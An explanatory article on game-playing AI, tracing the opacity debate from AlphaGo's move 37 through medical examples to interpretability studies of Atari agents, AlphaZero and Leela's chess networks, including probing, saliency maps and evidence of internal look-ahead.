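The language models developed their searches on 50 games. Li and colleagues then tested the searches in more than 400 environments, including games not used in development, against 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search with the same computing budget. Unlike Elo ratings, their rankings allow for cycles like the one involving KataGo and its adversary. Searches from several independent runs ranked near the top, and one ranked first in all four groups of tests. The researchers had picked that one as the most consistent, so its results probably overstate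 the method's strength a little, but the other runs support the general finding.

The new searches still need a simulator that can carry out each possible move, so they do not solve the problem Togelius and his colleagues raise about modern video games. In games where trained neural networks supplied the policy and the value, Li and colleagues claim only that the new searches remain competitive with the established ones.

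## Why did these successes draw attention to the opacity of deep networks?

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave a huge audience an example of *opacity*. DeepMind could read every number in the program, yet nobody could say or verify why it chose its most famous move. This hardly mattered in a game, because AlphaGo won. But researchers were already applying deep networks to medicine, driving and lending, where a wrong answer does more harm and people may be entitled to know the reasons. Most of the demand for explanations came from those fields, and some of it long predated AlphaGo.

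### Move 37

The move came in the second game, on 10 March. AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge, on the fifth line from the side of the board. Players usually avoid doing this so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take a large territory underneath. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move.

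One of the two figures from the program that became public was the probability that a human would play the move, which Google gave as 1 in 10,000 just after the match. It probably came from the policy network. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who had contributed to AlphaGo, explains that the search could override this network's human-like preferences when it found something better. With AlphaZero's selection rule, for example, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has an exploration bonus of only 0.004 after 800 visits to other moves. After a million visits, the bonus is about 0.52, partly because its multiplier c has risen from 1.25 to about 5.2. A long search in an even position could therefore try such a move.

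The figure estimates how likely a human is to play the move and doesn't measure how good the move is. Lee's best move, the 78th of the fourth game, also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat.

AlphaGo also estimated its chance of winning. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said that this estimate rose through the second half of game two while the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead. The estimate showed that AlphaGo rated its position highly, but not which stones or threats made the position good.

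Sources disagree even about how important the move was. The British Go Association calls it the apparent turning point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and treats the move mainly as a psychological blow. The essay also asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators' opinions.

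### Explaining the move and explaining the program

A year later, the roboticist Alan Winfield said of move 37, "We still can't explain it," in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* (2017). Go players had already explained it quite well. The day after the game, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, pointed out that AlphaGo had made an unusually early threat at move 15, and that move 37 helped to make it work. In September 2016 DeepMind published a longer analysis by three professionals, covering all five games of the match and three that AlphaGo had played against itself, as reported by Garlock (2016) in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*.

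These analyses explain why the move was good, but Winfield was asking why AlphaGo chose it, and the answers could differ. A program might pick a strong move because the position resembles others in which similar moves won, and the resemblance might have little to do with the reason a professional would give. Nobody could settle this by looking at AlphaGo's parameters, because no single parameter stands for an idea such as a threat. Each decision depends on a great many parameters, which also affect many other decisions.

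### From general learning to opacity

A general method can't depend on terms that people wrote for one game, so it learns its own. If it also learns without human examples, human theory may not describe what it has learned. Once it plays better than any person, experts can no longer tell its brilliant moves from its mistakes. The worry is that if similar networks help to treat patients, people may die from mistakes that no one recognises.

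Programmers could largely see how older engines evaluated a position. Suppose a hand-written chess evaluation gives a position +0.8, made up of +1.0 for an extra pawn, +0.3 for active pieces and −0.5 for an exposed king. A programmer who thinks the king is in more danger can change the −0.5. AlphaZero's network produces only the total. But the older engines were not fully transparent either, since no one could follow all of Deep Blue's thousands of factors or the millions of positions that Stockfish examined every second.

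The opacity comes from storing a learned evaluation in a network, not from generality itself. Pell's Metagamer could play a whole class of chess-like games, and people could read the value it gave to each piece. Stockfish plays only chess, and it became harder to read when its developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network. General methods tend to store learned evaluations in networks because nobody has written an evaluation for every game.

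Move 37 is poor evidence that learning without human examples leads to unfamiliar ideas, since AlphaGo had started from human games. AlphaZero is a better example because, as Crowder noted in January 2018, it had not studied opening theory, endgame technique or world championship games. Yet learning alone doesn't have to lead to unfamiliar ideas. AlphaGo Zero also started from random play, but its network still learned to predict about half of professional players' moves. Some ideas work well under the rules whoever is playing. Researchers can't assume that a network trained without human examples uses familiar concepts, but they can look for them, as later studies did.

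The match is good evidence that experts lose the ability to check superhuman play. The American Go E-Journal reported on 10 March that AlphaGo had calculated a high chance of winning from the middle of the game, when professionals still couldn't tell who was ahead. But in game four, after Lee's move 78, AlphaGo played several strange moves that lost points. Anyone who had just learned from move 37 to trust its strange moves had little reason to distrust these. Hassabis said the team would have to work out in London why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes, and Maddison said it was hard to identify which weakness had caused the loss.

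Still, experts can find some errors in a program that plays far better than they do. For example, people easily notice the danger to the ring of stones that KataGo fails to defend. A second program can also help check a move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would also have played move 37, after first exchanging one pair of moves. This makes it more likely that the move was sound, but KataGo's agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Go programs that learn by self-play share some weaknesses.

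### What changes in medicine

DeepMind encouraged people to think beyond Go. The statement after the match named disease diagnosis as a long-term goal, and Maddison said that many problems in medicine could be treated as search problems. Hospitals were already trying deep networks. A team at Mount Sinai in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on 12 years of records from 700,000 patients. One of its creators, Joel Dudley, said it could predict 90 diseases with very high accuracy.

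Deep Patient and AlphaGo both depend on layered networks whose workings people can't interpret. But Deep Patient learned from old patient records and could not test a treatment millions of times to see what happened, as a Go program can test a move. This makes errors in medicine harder to find than errors in Go, and they are also more harmful.

Aaron Bornstein described the clearest example in Nautilus in 2016. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could go home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But one of the simpler models produced rules that people could read, and one rule was to send home patients who also had asthma. These patients are extremely vulnerable, so the hospital had always sent them to intensive care, which worked so well that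 they rarely developed complications.

Testing would not have caught this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of the asthma patients in the records had severe complications, but 30% would have had them without intensive care. A model that predicts 3% matches the records, and it would also match more records from the same hospital. But if doctors rely on the model and send these patients home, the rate rises to 30%. According to the researchers who reported the case, the networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but the doctors discovered it only because another model was readable.

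This case supports the concern about opacity better than move 37 does, although it involves neither a general method nor superhuman skill. Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue had beaten in 1997, raised a related worry when he responded to AlphaZero in a *Science* editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018). He wrote that AI will sometimes fail to detect exceptions to its rules, so people and machines should combine their strengths.

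### What MuZero added

MuZero appeared in 2019, too late to influence this early reaction, but its search is harder to follow than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero searches using the real rules, so anyone can take a position from its tree, set it up on a board and see what the network was evaluating. MuZero's tree contains hidden states instead, which no one can read as board positions.

The moves in the tree are still readable. If MuZero's search includes a knight move, a reply and a capture, a person can play the same three moves on a real board. But the person can't see whether the hidden state still matches that board. If the hidden state is wrong about a pawn, the moves may look normal, and the only sign of the error may be an odd value. AlphaZero can also misjudge a position, but its search keeps every piece in the right place because it uses the actual rules of the game.

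Researchers can partly check a value in MuZero's search tree by giving the real position after the three moves to the representation function and comparing the resulting value with the tree's value. If the real position gives 0.1 and the tree gives 0.4, something has gone wrong, but researchers can't tell what from these two numbers. In Atari, this check requires an emulator that can save the game and try the actions.

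### How much does the search tree explain?

One reply to the concern is that programs like AlphaGo do leave a record of their reasons. The search tree shows which moves the program searched, which replies it predicted and how highly it rated the results. DeepMind's September 2016 commentaries included some of AlphaGo's assessments from the match, and Garlock notes that they favored the white stones.

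Falchi, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, compares the two parts of AlphaGo to the two kinds of thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The networks correspond to fast intuition and the tree search to slow, deliberate reasoning. On this view, people can inspect the deliberate part. Suppose AlphaGo chooses move B over move A because, after the best replies, B leads to a position worth 0.35 and A to one worth 0.20. A player can check this reason by judging whether the replies make sense. But the tree doesn't show why the last position is worth 0.35, because that number comes straight from the network. In a quiet position with no captures to calculate, the reason for that number may be all the player wants to know.

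Professionals offered their own interpretations of AlphaGo's play. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes its style in terms of *influence*, the effect of stones on the area around them. In one game AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line, which Go players traditionally regard as a losing strategy because it gains little territory. Baker and Fan explain that these stones kept White's groups apart, and that AlphaGo then slowly reduced White's influence from above and below.

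Accounts like Baker and Fan's taught players something useful. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok won a tournament game with one of AlphaGo's preferred opening sequences. His win shows that the sequence can work, but it doesn't show that Baker and Fan had found AlphaGo's reason for playing it, because they interpreted the moves without examining the network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models for medicine and criminal sentencing, objected to after-the-fact explanations in general. "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing," she told Nautilus, and asked whether people simply pick the one they want to be correct.

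### Can results replace explanations?

Some researchers thought that explanations mattered less than the critics claimed. In 2015 Zachary Lipton of the University of California, San Diego argued that with enormous datasets, researchers could "place faith in empirical success". Requiring a model to be readable might stop it from using patterns too complicated for people to follow. Dudley was similarly relaxed about Deep Patient, as long as clinical trials showed its predictions to be safe. He pointed out that doctors already prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work.

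Falchi makes this argument more carefully. After years of disagreement about expert intuition, Kahneman and another psychologist, Gary Klein, agreed on when to trust it. The main conditions were an environment regular enough to be predictable and a chance to learn its regularities through long practice. Falchi thinks the same conditions apply to deep learning, and that the training examples must also represent the situations in which people will use the system.

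Go meets these conditions unusually well because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise millions of times. Even so, years of good results did not reveal KataGo's weakness with rings of stones. Good results show how well a program handles the opponents and positions it has met, but they are weaker evidence of how it will handle an opponent who is looking for mistakes.

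Outside games, the test conditions often differ from the conditions of use. Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University produced in 1996 by automated trial and error. It distinguished two audio tones almost perfectly, although some of the parts it needed were not connected to the rest. Thompson found that it depended on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. When he copied the design to another batch of components, or even changed the temperature, the circuit failed completely. A clinical trial can reveal some of these problems, so Dudley's comparison with drugs is fair. But a trial in one hospital doesn't guarantee the same result in a hospital that treats its patients differently.

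### Do human experts do any better?

People can't fully explain their skills either. In March 2016, Quanta Magazine described AlphaGo as a way to capture something very like the intuition of strong Go players. In *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, an October 2016 report by the *Nature* journalist Davide Castelvecchi that Scientific American republished, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat said that a doctor can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that training a good doctor takes 20 years because the information isn't in books. The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi said that people trust their brains all the time with no idea how they work.

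This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete account of every decision, since no human expert could give one. It is a less convincing reason to trust networks as much as people. Experts have watched each other fail for centuries and know roughly what mistakes to expect, but networks can fail in ways that no person would. In 2014 a team led by Jeff Clune at the University of Wyoming found that image networks could mistake wiggly lines for a starfish and black and yellow stripes for a school bus. The same pictures fooled networks trained on different data, much as one attack works against several Go programs. A doctor can also answer further questions. The answers may be incomplete, but a colleague who hears "asthma patients are low risk" can object before a patient is sent home.

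### How much of the concern came from games?

The opacity of neural networks was a familiar problem long before AlphaGo. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a military vehicle when the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He discovered only after extensive tests that the network had been steering by the grass at the side of the road, and the bridge had no grass. From 2009 Jason Matheny asked analysts at IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, whether they would use a computer model to forecast events such as weapons tests. They were enthusiastic, provided they could explain its forecasts to someone like the secretary of defense.

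Legal and commercial concerns also drew attention to opacity. Castelvecchi's report came out seven months after the match and discusses driving, mammograms, loans and physics, but not AlphaGo. It notes that banks in many countries must by law give a reason for refusing a loan. Bornstein describes an insurance company that turned down an accurate neural network from IBM in favour of a less accurate model it could understand, even though every percentage point of accuracy was valuable to it. Winfield said that opacity "doesn't matter in the game of go", but he worried that a driverless car might crash and its makers be unable to tell a judge why.

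One of the first policy responses was Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up under David Gunning. At a DARPA conference in early 2016, Gunning presented a chart that showed deep networks among the most accurate methods but also the hardest to understand, and decision trees as less accurate but easier to understand. By 2017 the programme was funding 12 projects. Alan Fern of Oregon State University led one that trained a network to find which activity in another network mattered most for a decision. Fern said a complete trace of every unit would be useless because no person could interpret it. He hoped to apply the work to drones and unmanned vehicles.

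The European Union adopted new data-protection rules in 2016, to take effect in 2018. Scientific American's 2017 article says they give people a legal right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms. Lawyers have disputed this because the rules mention such an explanation only in their preamble, not in the binding articles. Bornstein also saw a practical difficulty, because the legislators had not specified what "transparency" means. The rules had been under negotiation since 2012 and concern decisions about individuals, such as the refusal of credit, so AlphaGo can't have prompted them.

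Games mainly provided publicity and an unusually clear example. According to Hassabis, more than 200 million people watched the match, far more than would read about pneumonia records. Move 37 was also easy to describe and turned out well, so it showed that a network can be right for reasons no one can give. The medical and driving cases showed why this opacity matters. They also required different kinds of explanation, as Winfield found when he led a working group on transparency standards at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He said that an elderly person with a care robot needs to understand different things about it than a safety tester or an accident investigator does.

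## Which human concepts have been found inside game-playing networks?

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but its chess network represents many concepts that human players use, including material, king safety and threats of checkmate. Researchers can detect these concepts in its hidden states with very simple models. It is harder to show that a network uses a concept to choose its moves. In Atari games, where this research began, people proposed many explanations of what agents had learned but tested few of them.

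### Maps of a deep Q-network

The 2015 version of DQN turned each set of frames into 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, then calculated the action values from them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded these numbers for 120,000 game states and mapped them with t-SNE, a method that plots each list of numbers as a point and keeps similar lists close together where possible. If two screens look different but land side by side, the network represents them in much the same way.

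A network also needs to tell apart screens that look alike. In Seaquest, a submarine refills its air when it surfaces with a rescued diver, but the player loses a life if it surfaces without one. Only a few pixels show whether there is a diver on board, so two nearly identical screens can require different actions.

The map has no labels, so Zahavy and colleagues coloured its points by features such as the player's position, the number of lives left and the network's value estimates. They found clusters of related situations, with smaller clusters inside them, and play moved between the clusters in regular ways. They concluded that DQN had learned an internal model of the game without being trained to. This is a much looser sense of "model" than MuZero's, since the clusters show how DQN groups situations but not that it can predict the next one. The method also depends on people choosing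 the right features to colour by. A cluster that seems to represent "few lives left" might represent something else that tends to happen late in a game.

### Which pixels matter?

A *saliency map* marks the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changed. The agents had policy and value outputs, and each output got its own map. For the policy,

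saliency of a patch = ½ · Σ (score before blurring − score after blurring)²

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the scores are the numbers the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The saliency of the ball's patch is ½ × (1.0² + 0.5² + 0²), or about 0.63. If blurring a corner of the screen changes none of the scores, the corner's saliency is zero.

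Some maps contradicted what Greydanus and colleagues had assumed from watching the agents play. Their Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had memorised a precise routine against a predictable opponent. That may be right, but the agent also had a memory of earlier frames. Blurring the ball in a single frame may have had little effect because the agent could still use its memory of the ball's path.

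The researchers also tested their method in a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents to imitate an expert and added "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. Other agents got meaningless pixels in the same place. Both groups played well and looked alike, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. When 31 students watched a Breakout agent of each kind, 36% correctly picked the one without hints as more robust, and 58% did after seeing the maps.

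### Moving the tunnel

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but a person has to guess why. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. The papers ran further experiments for only three of these claims. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

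Atrey and colleagues then tested three typical explanations, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the state of the game. Moving the bricks produces a normal screen, so it is a fairer test of whether the agent recognises a situation than blurring, which produces a screen that could never occur in play.

In Breakout, the saliency map lit up around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when they moved the tunnel left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle also changed the pattern. The agent's sensitivity evidently depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

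Amidar is a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the score display, as if the agent used the score to track its route. When the researchers falsified the score, for example by setting it to random numbers, the agent earned fewer points, so the display did affect its play. But the score's saliency stayed almost the same whether the agent's points fell a lot or only a little. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient. Moving the enemies closer barely changed their saliency.

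These tests covered one kind of agent and two games, so they don't show that every explanation based on a saliency map is wrong. DQN did dig tunnels in Breakout, but a highlighted tunnel doesn't show that the network has a general concept of one. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, then changing the game to test those hypotheses.

### How to probe for a chess concept

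Chess allows a more direct method, because players have named hundreds of concepts and programmers have written code to measure many of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used this code to label positions. They then trained small models, called probes, to predict the labels from AlphaZero's hidden states. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

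A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a position. For the *bishop pair*, the number is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. For *mobility*, it measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The team took concepts like mobility from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and pawn patterns.

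The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into 16,384 numbers, z. For a concept with a range of values, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w·z + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average (prediction − label)² + λ · Σ|w| + λ · |b|

The λ terms push most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the same kind of sum into a probability.

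The probe has to be simple because the position already contains the information needed to work out every concept. A powerful probe could compute from the squares of the pieces whether a queen is in danger, and its success would show nothing about AlphaZero. A weighted sum can't do much of this computation, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done it. As a check, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's input and on random labels. If a probe can compute a concept just as well from the input, as with the number of pieces, its success on the network is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

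They measured success on positions that the probe had not seen, using

r² = 1 − Σ(label − prediction)² / Σ(label − average label)²

Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 1, 2 and 6, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1.25. Always guessing the average, 3, would give a total of 14. So r² is 1 − 1.25/14, or about 0.91. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

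### What AlphaZero learned, and when

The team repeated this for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million steps of training. Plotting the scores by layer and training time shows where in the network a concept becomes readable and when it first appears. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the example of the bishop pair, which appears most clearly in the middle and later layers, very late in training. The table gives some of the other results.

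| Concept | How well the probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | Poorly before 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accurately, and better in each successive part of the network |
| Overall threats; imbalance between the two sides' pieces | Best in early layers, then much worse in later ones |
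| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Poorly everywhere |

Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. A second training run gave very similar results. Threats and imbalance become less readable in later layers. The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

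Most of the concepts that the probes failed to find involve pawns. AlphaZero may still represent pawn structure. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so the information is probably spread over more of the layer, and the probe can use only a small part. McGrath and colleagues also point out that there is no definite r² threshold above which a concept counts as present.

When the researchers examined the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score, they found 12 positions it had rated much too highly for White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore an imminent capture because its search will continue until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

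McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's value output from a weighted sum of human concepts, and repeated this at different stages of training. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000. When the formula used only the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

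Before seeing these results, Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by studying samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had learned the value of material, and that later versions improved most at judging attacks on the king.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, however. Early recorded games nearly always begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero started with all moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Chance also affected its preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs came to strongly prefer the Berlin defence as Black's reply, and the other two preferred an older alternative. Human players took a long time to appreciate the Berlin defence, which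 Kramnik made popular.

### A readable concept may not be a used one

A successful probe shows that a concept correlates with the network's hidden state, which McGrath and colleagues note is not proof of a cause. The network might represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. For example, if queens in danger tend to be far from their own pieces, a probe for danger could score well by detecting that distance. Testing the probe on more games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same correlation would hold there. The network might also compute a concept that has no effect on its move.

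A causal intervention could settle this, but it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its own king from the attacker. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, changing two concepts at once. Researchers can instead alter the network's hidden state and leave the board unchanged. This tests more directly whether the network uses the concept, but it can produce a combination of numbers that no real position would, and the network's response may then be uninformative. Atrey and colleagues raised the same objection to blurred Atari screens.

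Probing also finds only concepts that someone has thought to label. If AlphaZero had learned concepts that no human player knows, probing with labels from Stockfish would not reveal them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's hidden states for new concepts instead of starting from a list of human ones. They used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and extracted candidate concepts from the way the network represented those positions.

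A pattern in a network's hidden states may be meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers kept a candidate concept only if it was useful and new. It counted as useful if they could teach it to another AI agent. To test whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games, using a spectral analysis that breaks the hidden states down into their main patterns of variation. AlphaZero's games contained patterns that the human games did not.

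Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied *prototypes*, positions that illustrate a concept especially well, along with AlphaZero's moves in them. They became better at solving such positions, which suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. The study went further than the professionals' commentaries on AlphaGo because the researchers extracted the concepts from the network itself and tested whether people could apply them.

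Four people are too few to show how well the method would work for other players, or to measure its benefit precisely. Some of the improvement could come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Solving more positions as AlphaZero would also does not necessarily mean winning more games. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play optimally, whereas people have other aims. A grandmaster may sensibly choose a slightly worse move that a human opponent will find hard to answer. A position can also show a player which move to prefer without showing exactly what the network represents, so the player may learn a somewhat different concept that leads to the same moves.

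### Breaking Leela's network into features

Another way to find concepts without labels is to divide the network's calculation into small parts and work out what each part responds to. A single neuron, one unit of a layer, often takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided a network from the chess engine Leela into *sparse features* rather than neurons.

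Leela's network is a transformer with 15 blocks, and it represents each of the 64 squares by 1,024 numbers. In each block, an attention layer moves information between squares, and an MLP layer processes each square separately. The researchers trained a replacement for each of these layers to reproduce its output from 16,384 features, with only 30 active on any square. Since so few features are active at once, each one tends to specialise, which makes it easier to interpret.

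Three chess players then looked at the squares where a feature was most active and rated how consistent those squares were, from 1 to 5. They did the same for single neurons.

| Part of the network | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons, though the players' ratings are partly subjective. Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each feature in a selected group and checked it automatically. *Precision* is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and *recall* is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

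One feature responds to enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. That description fits 97.0% of the squares where the feature is active (its precision), and the feature is active on 86.6% of the squares that fit the description (its recall), so the description is a good one. Another feature responds to checks that force a player to lose a rook or queen. Its precision is 71.5%, but its recall is only 11.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means the human description is too broad. The network may have several features for different versions of this tactic, and the description covers them all. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the network's concept is not quite the one described.

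### Why did Leela's network nearly miss a mate in one?

Sparse features make causal interventions easier, because researchers can change one feature and see how the move probabilities change. Lin and colleagues did this in a position where White could checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A white bishop on d3 would protect the queen on h7, and a black knight on g7 blocked the black rook on f7 from defending the pawn.

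Without search, the network assigned the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it assigned to capturing the knight with a pawn. This failure was unusual, since the same network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. The table shows how different changes affected the probability of the mating move.

| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
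| Subtract twice the contribution of those three features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "defended by the black rook" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove that pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The bishop and rook results are good evidence that the network uses concepts a chess player would recognise. When the researchers made the pawn on h7 look defended, features for a queen attack on that square weakened, and the mate became less likely. The fall to 0.7% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a feature twice removes it and then pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction, possibly to a value it would never normally take.

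The pawn on g2 was surprising because it has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues think the pawn made the network overestimate White's need to defend, which favoured a more cautious move. They found that switching off the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. That later feature is usually stronger when the player's own queen is protected. They think the network therefore treated the queen as exposed and became more likely to move it.

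The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Switching off the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by about 62 percentage points, but suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised it by only 3.6. Another proposed link, a feature for threats from Black's rook or queen, changed the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. The experiments show that the signal for the g2 pawn caused the wrong move, but how it did so is still mostly unknown.

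The replacement layers are also imperfect copies. Their features account for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output but miss the rest, and some features have no clear interpretation. Lin and colleagues studied only one network and explained just a few positions in detail.

A correct account of where a network handles a concept may apply only in some conditions. Litman studied Maia-3, a chess transformer trained to imitate people at different levels, which takes a player's Elo rating as an input. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the separate parts of its attention layers, and measured the effect on the network's score for a move. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's parameters, the calculation shifted towards deeper layers for every type of move he tested. The shift was largest for *knight forks*, in which a knight attacks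 the king and queen at once. For these moves, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network.

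## Do these networks plan internally, and does the plan decide the move?

Some game-playing networks work out future moves without a tree search, and those moves influence what they play. The best evidence comes from Leela's chess network and from agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. But the plan doesn't always decide the move. In thousands of chess puzzles, Leela's network finds the right move partway through its calculation and then outputs a different one.

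### Future moves inside Leela's network

A network can find good moves without looking ahead. For example, a knight fork has a recognisable shape on the board, so a network could learn to play forks from their shape alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network does look ahead. They studied the network without its search. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without it is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

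The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge by appearance. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a much smaller network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

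Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can alter one square at a time. For the first test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as moving one piece, that spoiled the winning move. They picked changes that the smaller network hardly reacted to, so that the difference was a subtle one. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered puzzle. If the winning move becomes less likely, that square held information the network needed. They measured the effect in log odds:

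log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes 50% to 37%. The network's choice of a knight move therefore depended heavily on a square that the rook had not yet reached.

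In a second test, Jenner and colleagues examined how this information travels. Each of the network's attention heads has 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. They switched off that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5; a drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Switching off the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

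The network apparently uses some of its heads to compute what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached. Many heads follow the movements of one kind of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which continued beyond the third move. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. These results make it less likely that h4 matters simply because it looks dangerous.

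In the third test, a probe tried to read the future move directly. It received the square of the first move and gave every other square y a score:

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(first move's square))

Here h is the list of numbers for a square, and U and V are grids of weights that the probe learns. In 92% of puzzles, the square with the highest score was where the third move would land. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was right in only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

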